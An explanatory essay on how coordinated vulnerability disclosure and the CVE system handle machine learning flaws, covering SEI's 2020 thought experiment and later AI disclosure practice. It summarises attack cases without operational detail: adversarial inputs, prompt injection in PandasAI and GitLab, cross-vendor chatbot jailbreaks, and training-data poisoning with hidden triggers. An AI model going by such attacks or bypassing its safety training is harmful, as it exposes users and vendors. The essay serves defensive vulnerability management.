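# Applying CERT/CC coordinated vulnerability disclosure to machine learning flaws

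## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and what does it assume?

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), people who find a security flaw in software tell those who can fix it before they tell everyone else. Usually the finder reports the flaw privately, the software's maker prepares a fix, and both publish on an agreed date. This is a compromise between publishing every detail at once, which gives attackers a method while users have no defence, and never publishing, which leaves users unaware of a danger that attackers may find for themselves.

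Much of the usual advice comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) condensed nearly three decades of this work into advice for anyone who finds a flaw, receives a report of one or has to act on it. They present the guide as a record of what has worked, expressly not as a standard.

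By 2019 Householder and his co-authors had a wiki copy of the report online, with a quick-start page for the many readers who had remarked on its length. The current web edition, CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, rearranges the material into tutorials, explanations, how-to "recipe cards" and reference pages. It also adds passages on artificial intelligence. SEI researchers had already looked at that subject in 2020, when they asked what would happen if machine learning flaws went through the same disclosure process.

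### Definitions and principles

Householder and colleagues define a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A security policy here is a rule about who may do what with a system. Some of these rules are unwritten but widely understood, such as the rule that opening a photograph must not give a stranger control of a laptop. The definition covers more than bugs, since the cause may be a coding mistake, a design or configuration choice, an unexpected interaction between systems, or a change in the surroundings of a system that used to be safe. However, a program that gives a wrong answer has a vulnerability only if the failure lets someone violate a security policy.

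CERT/CC defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as the process of gathering information from finders, coordinating how stakeholders share it, and disclosing vulnerabilities and their mitigations, including to the public. Throughout the process, everyone who knows about a flaw keeps asking what they should do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CVD deals with flaws in a product, such as Windows 11. Finding and patching the individual computers that run the product is a separate job, called vulnerability management, which mostly begins after disclosure.

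CERT/CC's seven principles assume that vulnerabilities will never run out. The first is harm reduction, a term from public health. Since nobody can remove every flaw, the aim is to help defenders act without giving attackers a bigger advantage. Participants should presume that reporters are acting in good faith, and all sides should say early what they intend to do, because surprise does damage. Rewards, such as public credit or money, usually work better than punishment. Participants should also borrow from existing codes of professional ethics and learn from each case. The last principle is more of a warning that disclosure is a "wicked problem", a planners' term for a problem with no right answers, only better and worse ones.

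The presumption of good faith can affect whether researchers work with vendors. In a survey by a working group convened by the US Department of Commerce, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor, and only 15% expected payment. A vendor can address that fear with a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test and report in good faith.

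Five roles recur in almost every case:

- The finder identifies the vulnerability. Many finders are professionals, but one was a five-year-old who got into his father's Xbox Live account by holding down the space bar.
- The reporter tells the vendor or a coordinator. This is usually the finder.
- The vendor made or maintains the product and is responsible for updating it. A student with one free app counts, as does a multinational.
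- The deployer runs the product and has to install the fix.
- The coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that passes information between the others and helps to settle disputes.

One organisation can hold several roles. A cloud provider is often both vendor and deployer, and CERT/CC has at various times played all five.

### One bug from discovery to deployment

Suppose a researcher is testing a document viewer on her own machine and finds that a malformed image makes version 4.2 write past the end of its allotted memory. An attacker could build a file that exploits this error to run their own code. Householder and colleagues divide such a case into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

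Her report should give the exact versions affected, how she found the problem, code or instructions that reproduce it, the likely impact, and any deadline, such as a conference talk. She can name the type of flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of kinds of weakness. Her bug is one example of CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write, which is a mistake that thousands of programs may contain.

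She writes to the vendor's security address. Vendors commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours, but this one doesn't reply, so she reports the flaw to CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC, its staff first check the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is too minor or they lack the time. If they accept, they try to reach the vendor and plan an embargo, a period when everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret.

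Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report by default, whether or not a patch exists. This rule took effect on 9 October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). Its staff already regard 45 days as tough for a large organisation. CERT/CC publishes sooner if there is evidence of attacks, and later if the fix requires changing an industry standard or the core of an operating system. Across the industry, the normal range in 2017 was 45 to 90 days. CERT/CC's guidance on embargoes also requires a definite end date and forbids extending an embargo repeatedly to put off publication indefinitely.

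Once the vendor answers, its engineers try to reproduce the fault. If they succeed, they decide how urgent it is, often using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. A score does not always match what matters to a particular vendor or deployer, so Householder and colleagues advise against hard cutoffs, such as looking only at reports that score above 7.0.

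During remediation, the vendor isolates the faulty code, checks for other ways an attacker could reach it, fixes it, tests the fix and packages the result as version 4.3. The researcher may also test the patch. If the work takes a long time, the vendor can offer a temporary workaround, such as instructions for turning off image previews.

Before anyone publishes a flaw, it needs a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID. This is a public identifier for one vulnerability, so that the vendor's advisory, the researcher's blog post and a hospital's scanning software all use the same name for it. A vulnerability can still end up with more than one ID. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library, got two after more than one party found it.

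A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign CVE IDs, and many vendors are CNAs for their own products. CERT/CC prefers to let a vendor that is a CNA assign the ID. It assigns the ID itself when no affected vendor is a CNA, or when a vendor declines.

CERT/CC sends the vendor and the researcher a draft of its advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, one to two weeks before the publication date. All three typically publish on that date. The CVE record goes onto the public CVE List, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds its own entry with extra information such as a severity score.

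None of this protects anybody until deployers install version 4.3. Patching takes effort, and people often do it because they know about a vulnerability, so fewer of them install a fix when the vendor includes it in a routine update without mentioning it. This is a large part of the case for publishing vulnerabilities.

### When many vendors share a flaw

The document viewer had one vendor, but a flaw in an image library that two hundred products include involves many. The library's developer writes the fix, and then every product's vendor has to build it in, test it and ship an update. Householder and colleagues call this a vertical supply chain. A horizontal supply chain is worse because each vendor has written its own version of the same faulty design, such as a network protocol with a mistake in its specification, and must write its own fix. As of 2017, CERT/CC's most complex case was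 still a set of flaws of this kind from 2002 in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. In another case, its staff identified more than 23,000 Android apps that mishandled encrypted connections, and they dealt with thousands of vendors.

Coordination gets harder as more parties take part. If N parties all talk to one another, they need N(N − 1)/2 channels, which is 10 for five parties and 1,225 for fifty. CERT/CC has usually acted as a hub, talking with each party separately, which reduces the number of channels but can make the coordinator a bottleneck. More parties also make secrecy harder to keep. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^N, or about 10% with ten parties and 63% with a hundred.

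Timing causes the most bitter arguments. If Vendor A finishes its fix first, it wants to protect its customers, but its announcement would expose the customers of Vendor B, which is still working on its own fix. Householder and colleagues see no single right answer, but they have found it effective to remind the fast vendor that it may be the slow one next time, and that coordinators tend to exclude vendors who repeatedly publish early from later cases.

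By 2022, many cases involved shared components. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) therefore dropped the distinction between two-party and multi-party disclosure and proposed a formal protocol, Vultron, that tracks the state of the report, the embargo and the case for each participant.

### Some machine learning basics

Machine learning (ML) systems are software and can have all the ordinary bugs. They also contain a model with a large set of numbers, its parameters, that nobody wrote by hand. In training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here L(θ) is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on the examples, and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest,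 so moving the opposite way lowers the loss over many steps.

Gradient descent is an ML algorithm, a mathematical procedure that anyone may use. A training run produces a model object, which is a particular trained model in a file that its developer can number, distribute and later replace. The same algorithm produces many model objects, and a weakness may be in just one of them or in nearly all of them.

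An adversarial input is crafted to make a model err even though the code runs as its programmers intended. Given an image classifier f and a picture x that it labels correctly, an attacker looks for a change δ, perhaps too small for a person to notice, that makes f(x + δ) wrong. The attacker can use the same calculus as training, but adjusts the picture to raise the loss instead of adjusting the parameters to lower it.

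Such an error is hard to treat as a single defect because a model's correctness is statistical. Developers train the model on a sample of examples and judge it by its error rate on others. An image classifier that is right 98% of the time will mislabel about 20 pictures in every 1,000, and typically no single faulty parameter causes any of those errors. Retraining may correct those 20 but cause the model to mislabel others. Language models also often pick each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

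### Five assumptions

The document viewer case went mostly smoothly because it met five conditions. CERT/CC's advice depends on all five, though each sometimes fails even in ordinary software.

1. There is an identifiable vendor. Householder and colleagues reason that in most cases the vendor is the party best placed to correct a flaw at its source. Reports stall when a company has gone bankrupt or an open-source team has scattered. For ML the doubt goes deeper, and CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, a page of the web edition, concedes as much: no vendor stands behind gradient descent.

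2. The product has versions. A report names the versions affected, a patch turns 4.2 into 4.3, and deployers check which one they have. Cloud services fit less neatly. Their operators can repair the running system in place, sometimes within minutes, and often no public disclosure follows.

3. The fault is reproducible. Replicating a report's main claims is how a vendor tells a real vulnerability from a mistaken one. Where engineers cannot do it, they have to weigh the reporter's reputation against the claimed impact, and whether the behaviour is reproducible at all is a common subject of dispute.

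4. A fix is feasible, and within weeks or months. Householder and colleagues treat mitigation advice as at best a temporary substitute for a full fix. Some connected devices already break this assumption, because updating them means sending a person to touch each one, or because the maker never built in a way to update them.

5. Temporary secrecy does more good than harm. During an embargo the vendor gains time and attackers, with luck, learn nothing. The benefit shrinks quickly once others know, and even a rumour that a feature has a flaw can be enough for a skilled person to find it. The time also has to be good for something. If neither a fix nor a workaround is coming, users spend the embargo exposed and unaware of it, and CERT/CC's 45 days run out whether or not the vendor has a patch.

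## What happens if a machine learning flaw is treated as a software vulnerability?

Four SEI researchers, including Householder, asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) what would happen if machine learning flaws got CVE IDs and went through the disclosure process, even though they fit its assumptions badly.

They chose the CVE ID because government patching and commercial scanners both depend on it. The US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have one, so when a government rule tells federal civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take that to mean the ones in the database. A commercial scanner that recognises version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, for example, looks up the CVE IDs for that version and recommends an update. A flaw without an ID may not reach the list that an IT department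 works through, even if researchers have known about it for years.

Spring and colleagues ran the thought experiment twice, first giving IDs to ML algorithms and then to model objects. Each time they went through six services from a framework published by FIRST, an international forum of security response teams:

- Discovery: finding vulnerabilities.
- Report intake: receiving reports and deciding which are urgent.
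- Analysis: working out the cause and possible countermeasures.
- Coordination: sharing the information with those who can act on it.
- Disclosure: announcing the vulnerability.
- Response: finding the affected systems and protecting them.

They left out ordinary bugs in ML software, such as a memory error in Google's TensorFlow library that already had a CVE ID, because the existing process handles those. They also left out fairness, equity, stability and similar attributes, reasoning that people don't usually treat these as security questions. A hiring model that marks women down would fall outside both experiments, however much harm it did.

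What counts as a vulnerability can change as the world changes. Stickers on a stop sign became a security problem for ML only when cars began using ML to recognise the signs. Householder has made the same point about buildings, which were not vulnerable to aeroplanes before aeroplanes existed.

### A flaw in gradient descent

The first experiment had a real test case in Vulnerability Note VU#425163, which CERT/CC published in March 2020. The note warns that attackers can force arbitrary mistakes on classifiers trained with gradient descent. It says that finding an adversarial input that gets the label an attacker wants takes from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

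The note gives three examples. An attacker can craft an audio clip that speech recognition transcribes as words the attacker chose, or wear eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. Researchers also made Tesla's Autopilot change lanes on a closed course by putting stickers on the road.

CERT/CC notified no vendors, left the note's CVSS fields blank and wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary layers of defence around the model and adversarial training, which means including attack examples in the training data. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that they will fail. The note has CERT/CC's own VU number but no CVE ID.

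It isn't clear that gradient descent is to blame. Spring and colleagues concede that nobody has isolated the root cause, so nobody knows which lines of code to change or which algorithm to use instead. Assigning an ID to gradient descent would treat it as the cause before anyone had shown that it is.

Discovery would change little, except that many more people would count as vulnerability finders. They would include everyone who wrote one of the more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples that one tracker listed since 2014. The difficulties would begin at intake, when someone has to decide how serious the flaw is.

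### Scoring it: 10 out of 10

An analyst produces a CVSS base score by picking an option for each of eight metrics, assuming a "reasonable worst case". Here are the choices Spring and colleagues made for VU#425163, with their CVSS version 3.1 weights.

| Metric | Choice | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | Some systems accept inputs from anywhere |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | Software can automate the attack |
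| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | The attacker may not need an account |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | The victim doesn't have to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Selects the formula | Fooling the model also changes what the car or robot around it does |
| Confidentiality | None | 0 | Set aside for the exercise |
| Integrity | High | 0.56 | The attacker controls the model's answer |
| Availability | High | 0.56 | The car could crash |

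The formulas are in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page from the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database. The first four weights give the exploitability score:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The last three combine into a single impact figure, which then goes into the formula for a changed scope:

1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064

7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 5.76

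The base score is 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89), or about 10.4, which the formula caps at 10.0. The flaw gets the maximum score even though the analyst assumed that no secrets leak.

Spring and colleagues thought this score was probably unreasonable, or at least inconsistent with other vulnerabilities' scores. An analyst who scores a flaw in a document viewer can picture how people use the viewer. People can use an algorithm for almost anything, so its worst case is the worst case among all the products that contain it. If the same flaw only made an app misfile holiday photos, with an unchanged scope and a low impact on integrity, the formula would give 5.3. But each ID gets only one base score, so the car's score of 10.0 would also apply to the photo app.

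They allowed that the flaw might really be that bad, but they suspected CVSS was at fault because people already complained that it worked poorly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. When version 3.1 came out, SecurityWeek reported that healthcare and industrial specialists had long found the scores misleading. Version 4 rates the impact on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately, as the security company Sophos explains in *Prioritizing patching*. An analyst can therefore rate the impact on a classifier separately from the impact on the car that uses it, but an analyst scoring only an algorithm still has to guess which car uses it, if any does.

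### Who has it, and what can they do?

Once a flaw has an ID and a score, a security team would need to know whether it runs anything affected. Vendors rarely reveal which algorithms they use, and some might resist doing so by claiming trade secrecy. There would probably be no simple way to scan for the algorithms either, so staff would have to label their inventories largely by hand. Spring and colleagues saw that flaws could end up with IDs that nobody ever matches to a deployed system.

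It could also leave owners knowing exactly which of their systems are vulnerable but with no fix to install. The authors called this a bit overdramatic, since owners can still restrict access to a system or decide that it isn't worth the risk. They predicted instead that some owners would discover they had taken on more vulnerable systems than they realised, and would reconsider whether they needed them.

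There is also little left to coordinate. The researchers who found the weakness would wonder why it was getting an identifier years after they had published it, and nobody has a list of products to work from. Academic researchers and security staff also use the same terms differently. In academic work on attacks, a "threat model" is usually a mathematical assumption, such as a limit on how far an attacker may alter each image. Security staff use the phrase for what they have found real attackers can do, and an attacker who can write to a file can usually change all of it.

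Spring and colleagues hoped that a CVE ID would at least start some conversations between these groups. That benefit is plausible but modest, and it's not obvious that it requires an ID. CERT/CC had already published a note that could start the same conversations without triggering anyone's patching deadlines.

### Do the CVE rules allow it?

CERT/CC is a CNA, so the authors checked whether its staff would be justified in assigning a CVE ID to VU#425163 under the version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* that took effect in March 2020.

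Under the rules, an issue can count as a vulnerability in three ways. If the product's owner considers it one, the CNA must agree. If the CNA finds that the issue violates the product's security policy, the CNA should treat it as a vulnerability. If the CNA has only a report of a new vulnerability with some negative impact, the CNA may treat the issue as a vulnerability.

Algorithms have been given vulnerability IDs before. MD5, a method of computing short fingerprints of files, got one because it let attackers produce different files with the same fingerprint. But the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, publishes the specification for MD5, while nobody owns or maintains gradient descent. The basic method for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s, and its inventors are the closest thing to a vendor, though the authors admitted that inventors fit that role poorly.

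They didn't think the lack of an owner ruled out an ID, because abandoned software can have vulnerabilities too. But that doesn't establish who is supposed to fix the vulnerability. They considered patents, noting that a company can patent a particular model for a particular purpose but generally not an algorithm such as logistic regression. They said they could not settle the ownership question to their satisfaction.

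The security policy test works better. For a classifier, the policy could be an acceptable error rate. Suppose an operator tolerates mistakes on 2% of images. An attacker who sends a stream of crafted images that the model nearly always gets wrong would violate that policy, although security analysts may find a policy about probabilities hard to reason with. Some systems will surely suffer a negative impact, because so many use gradient descent. Spring and colleagues considered the second and third tests, plus the CNA's discretion, sufficient.

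When products are vulnerable because they share a specification or function, the number of CVE IDs depends on whether there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own ID. Floating-point arithmetic, the approximate way in which computers handle decimals, is an example of this case, because it has known errors that programmers know how to work around safely. If there is no secure way, one ID covers every affected product. The authors knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that the flaw should get one ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) still contain this test.

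This step is less certain than it looks, because a secure method may exist even if none is known. A CNA that is uncertain should assign a separate ID to each vulnerable codebase. One could also argue that a model that receives only trusted inputs is already being used securely.

Spring and colleagues had little difficulty with the remaining requirements. The flaw was public and had no CVE ID, it fell within CERT/CC's remit, and customers controlled systems that contained it. They concluded that VU#425163 seemed to deserve an ID under the rules, partly because they read the last rule as requiring CNAs to consider nothing else. The rule's wording is less strict. CNAs "SHOULD NOT" consider other factors, but if they do and somebody escalates the case, the CNA above them should assign the ID. Outside the part of the rules that Spring and colleagues examined, every CVE entry must also list an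 affected product and its affected or fixed versions, and gradient descent has no versions to list.

In discussions with CERT/CC's analysts, several people preferred to treat the flaw as a type of weakness, with a CWE entry. The flaw's lack of an owner came up repeatedly. Some also pointed out that attackers can reach certain models much more easily than others, so the use of gradient descent doesn't show that anyone can exploit a given product. Many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, which is awkward when the only known response is to put more defences around the model.

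The dispute is partly about whether gradient descent is more like a faulty protocol or a category of vulnerability. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a set of slides on the same work, noted that faulty protocols get CVE IDs and categories of vulnerability do not. Gradient descent should therefore have an ID if it is like a faulty protocol, but it belongs in the CWE catalogue if it is more like a category such as the out-of-bounds write.

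The catalogue already had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links it to six specific vulnerabilities, including a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Windows Hello sign-in. This seems a more natural way to use the two systems, with the general problem in the CWE and an ID for each product where it causes a security failure. Spring and colleagues wrote that either the rules or the analysts' intuitions might have to change, but did not choose between them.

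### The T-shirt that hides its wearer

The second experiment starts with a downloadable model. In 2019 Xu and colleagues printed a pattern on a T-shirt that stopped two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. Both were trained on COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs. Spring and colleagues gave the flaw a made-up identifier, "CVE-tee".

Xu and colleagues had not released their code or said exactly which model files they fooled. Spring and colleagues inferred from the paper that at least two public downloads were vulnerable, one for each detector. The inference is reasonable, but a vendor receiving this as a report would first want to see the shirt work on its own file.

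Something like CVE-tee may already have happened. In 2019 Apple fixed a vulnerability in Face ID, CVE-2019-8760, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but it released no details of the changes.

A model object suits the CVE system better than an algorithm does because it has a defined version and can stay in use for years. The YOLOv2 file, for example, had been available since 2016. Some models exist only briefly during training or development, and the authors thought these might not warrant CVE IDs.

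The advice can also be much more specific. For gradient descent in general, it's hard to say more than that an operator could change the surroundings, the sensor, the software before or after the model, or the monitoring. For CVE-tee, a site that uses cameras to detect people could require everyone to wear a uniform and have guards enforce it. Or it could switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt. The site's operator can take either measure, though neither repairs the model.

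Assigning a vulnerability ID to a model is also difficult because the model may have many versions. Faster R-CNN began as a MATLAB program in 2015. Its creators later released a Python version, and others followed for the popular ML toolkits PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras. Developers can train or adapt any of these versions to make further models. Somebody would have to decide which versions and models are similar enough to share an ID, and then find the products that contain them. Spring and colleagues also left open whether the ID should go to the training framework or the data set instead of the model.

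One algorithm can produce many vulnerable models, so the number of CVE IDs would rise. The authors expected no more than several hundred new IDs a year, a small addition to the roughly 20,000 that CNAs assigned in 2019. That estimate depends heavily on how many derivatives share an ID and how many people report flaws. Most of the new entries would also score above 9.0, in the "critical" band, because the worst-case problem remains.

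A larger worry is that as of 2020 every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner was defending it. Every ML system on the market would therefore have at least one open CVE ID. Spring and colleagues thought this might not be bad, since it would warn buyers to be careful. But a warning on every product doesn't help buyers choose between products, and people who see hundreds of critical alerts with no patch may learn to ignore them.

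CVE IDs could also deter researchers from sharing their models. A graduate student who releases a detector for others to build on may be embarrassed by a CVE ID, especially if every other detector has the same flaw and nobody can fix it. If the student kept the model private to avoid this, other researchers couldn't use it.

The paper expressed hope that the two communities could get past this. It pointed to makers of medical devices, who had gradually learned to work with security teams, with help from US regulators and an industry group for sharing security information. It also mentioned OpenAI's release of its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months as an attempt at coordinated disclosure. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI was holding back its own product over what people might do with it, whereas an embargo gives a vendor time to fix a flaw that somebody else has found.

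### Publishing without notice

In both experiments, the sharpest conflict is over timing. ML researchers who study attacks tend to publish them without warning anyone who develops or uses the affected model, which Spring and colleagues call "zero notification". Some security researchers do the same with ordinary software, but most of their colleagues disapprove. In ML it was the norm, and Spring and colleagues doubted that academics under pressure to publish quickly would agree to wait.

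The two habits can coexist as long as nobody attaches CVE IDs to these papers. If a researcher posted an attack on a widely used model one evening and a CNA gave it an ID by morning, security teams would find a new, probably critical entry in their queues before the vendor had time to prepare even a workaround. The researcher would have behaved badly by the standards of software security, even though publishing this way is normal in ML.

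Spring and colleagues were almost certain that this conflict would arise but declined to predict how it would end. I expect the outcome to differ between their two cases, but they treat the cases alike and say that moving the ID from the algorithm to the model does nothing to ease the conflict. With a few weeks' notice of CVE-tee, a site could order infrared cameras before anyone published the pattern, but it isn't obvious who should receive advance notice of a flaw in gradient descent.

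### The verdict

The paper makes no strong recommendation for or against CVE IDs for algorithms or models. It describes the changes as both minor and revolutionary. The CVE rules could stay as they were, there would be few extra IDs, and security teams already struggled with hidden components and dubious CVSS scores. But the IDs would stay open for an unknown length of time, and security operations staff would have to deal with a research community that didn't share their language or publishing habits.

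Spring and colleagues recommended that ML engineers, security staff and the researchers who attack models build ways to communicate, regardless of what happened to the IDs. They thought many of the harder changes would benefit both sides, but were unsure whether anyone would have time to make them.

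## How are reports of AI flaws handled in practice?

In November 2023 the SEI set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which brings some of these groups together. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team draws on cybersecurity, AI and ML experts from across the university. They analyse and respond to security incidents involving AI, and research ways to mitigate vulnerabilities. Their remit ranges from shopping and lifestyle products to defence, and they give priority to critical infrastructure.

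People report AI flaws to AISIRT through the same CERT/CC web form used for other software. Reports can also arrive through FLARE-AI, a newer website for reporting AI flaws. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the reports and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT's work, thinks many AI flaws have never reached anyone who could act on them. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she adds that people who do report a flaw often tell only one vendor, without checking whether other products share it.

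CERT/CC's published notes give a rough idea of what comes in, though many reports never lead to a note. Of the 15 notes dated from 14 January to 11 July 2025 in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database*, four are about AI products:

- PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training models, had several flaws in how it loads saved files. Flaws of this kind can let a booby-trapped file run an attacker's code.
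- PandasAI, a tool for questioning data in plain language, was open to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a language model to follow the attacker's instructions. Here it could end with the attacker running any Python code they liked.
- The other two notes concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. One note is about ChatGPT alone and the other is about several competing chatbots.

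The file-loading flaws are ordinary software bugs, and PandasAI at least had an ordinary consequence. Jailbreaks are a harder test of the process.

### Two jailbreaks and eight chatbots

The ChatGPT case followed the standard procedure. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. By then OpenAI had mitigated the problem, and a spokesperson thanked Dave Kuszmar, who had reported it.

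Kuszmar also reported one of the two jailbreaks described in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), and Jacob Liddle reported the other. Each jailbreak used prompts that got a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and almost the same prompts worked on several companies' products. CERT/CC staff listed eight affected services for the first jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven for the second. They considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought its reach across so many systems made it more dangerous.

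CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17. Microsoft is missing from the list of vendors, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services.

CERT/CC published a statement from only one company, DeepSeek. DeepSeek's staff had reviewed an example in which the model seemed to reveal its internal settings, and concluded that the model had made them up, so nothing had leaked. They called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC's vendor table accordingly marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but its description of the same jailbreak lists DeepSeek among the affected services. Both entries can be correct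 only if being open to a jailbreak doesn't count as being affected by a vulnerability.

The outcome for users is also unclear. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its entries for the other six companies record no statement and an "unknown" status. The note gives no version numbers or CVE ID. A hospital using one of these chatbots could learn from the note that the problem exists, but not whether its own service still has it.

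This was another case of a horizontal supply chain, with each vendor responsible for its own fix. CERT/CC warned seven companies and published on a single date, probably more than a lone reporter would have managed, but it couldn't get the companies to agree publicly on what had gone wrong.

### Where the CVE Program puts the ID

Under CVE Program rules that took effect on 25 August 2026, CNAs may not assign or refuse an ID solely because a product uses AI or machine learning. Members of the program's board had earlier discussed this "technology neutral" approach on its podcast, We Speak CVE. An AI flaw therefore has to pass the same tests as any other. It must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, and the affected product must be named, but there doesn't have to be a fix.

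This process worked for a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only some users may read. The record reproduced by GCVE lists the affected versions, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. It classes the flaw under CWE-1427, a type of weakness for programs that don't make input safe before passing it to a language model. The ID is therefore for the flaw in GitLab, while prompt injection in general has a CWE entry, much as CERT/CC's analysts had wanted for gradient descent.

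The rules are harder to apply to jailbreaks. CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule doesn't mention chatbots, but a CNA could easily apply it to their safety training, which nobody expects to be perfect. Another CNA could argue that safety training is fundamentally ineffective if the same few sentences bypass it in eight products. A CNA that still can't decide after a good faith effort should assign an ID so that people can discuss the issue under one name.

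The program has been working on more specific advice since at least 8 January 2025, when the CVE Board (2025) heard that a working group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get IDs. On 1 October, the Board discussed the group's draft playbook, which covered prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Board members were still asking for a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and hadn't decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

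NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, arguing that a model tricked by a crafted input is still doing what it was trained to do. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query because a website failed to check what the user typed. People blame the website in that case. NVIDIA argues that a CVE ID for the model would add nothing, since all models are open to this kind of attack. It allows a possible exception when somebody deliberately poisons the training data so that a model misbehaves when given a hidden trigger, because the result is a particular bad file that people can identify and stop using.

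The argument is strong for adversarial inputs in general, and it avoids leaving every model on the market with an open CVE ID. It's weaker where the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, because refusing is then part of the model's purpose and a jailbreak makes it fail at that. Sometimes the model itself also needs repair, as when Apple fixed Face ID in 2019 by improving its models. Even so, customers update a phone or an application, so it's usually more useful to name the product in the record.

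It is uncertain how well existing CVE records capture AI flaws. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) treats the CVE program's readiness for them as an open question. The study used a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025. Its categories separate flaws in the AI supply chain from adversarial attacks on AI, a distinction that CVE IDs don't make.

### What vendors say they will accept

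Vendors have to be willing to read a report before they can act on it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh studied which reports 264 AI vendors tell researchers they will accept. They took the companies from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, then looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms (which pay people for finding flaws) and through search engines.

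A study of 264 vendors found policy documents for 168 of them. The other 96, or 36%, had no channel for reports, not even an email address for security problems. About 40% of all vendors offered money for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that provide generative models the share was 48%. Piao and colleagues extracted 140 mentions of specific AI flaws from these policies and counted how often vendors declared each kind in or out of scope. Some of the results were:

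| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are less firm than they sound because they rest on few policies. Nine policies accept reports of model extraction, which is 90% of those that take a position on it but only about 3% of the 264 vendors. Only one of the seven policies that mention hallucination accepts reports of it, so the rate would double if one more company switched from refusing to accepting them. The paper's summary gives the hallucination rate as 17%, which is the one acceptance divided by the six refusals. The correct denominator is all seven mentions,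 which gives 14%.

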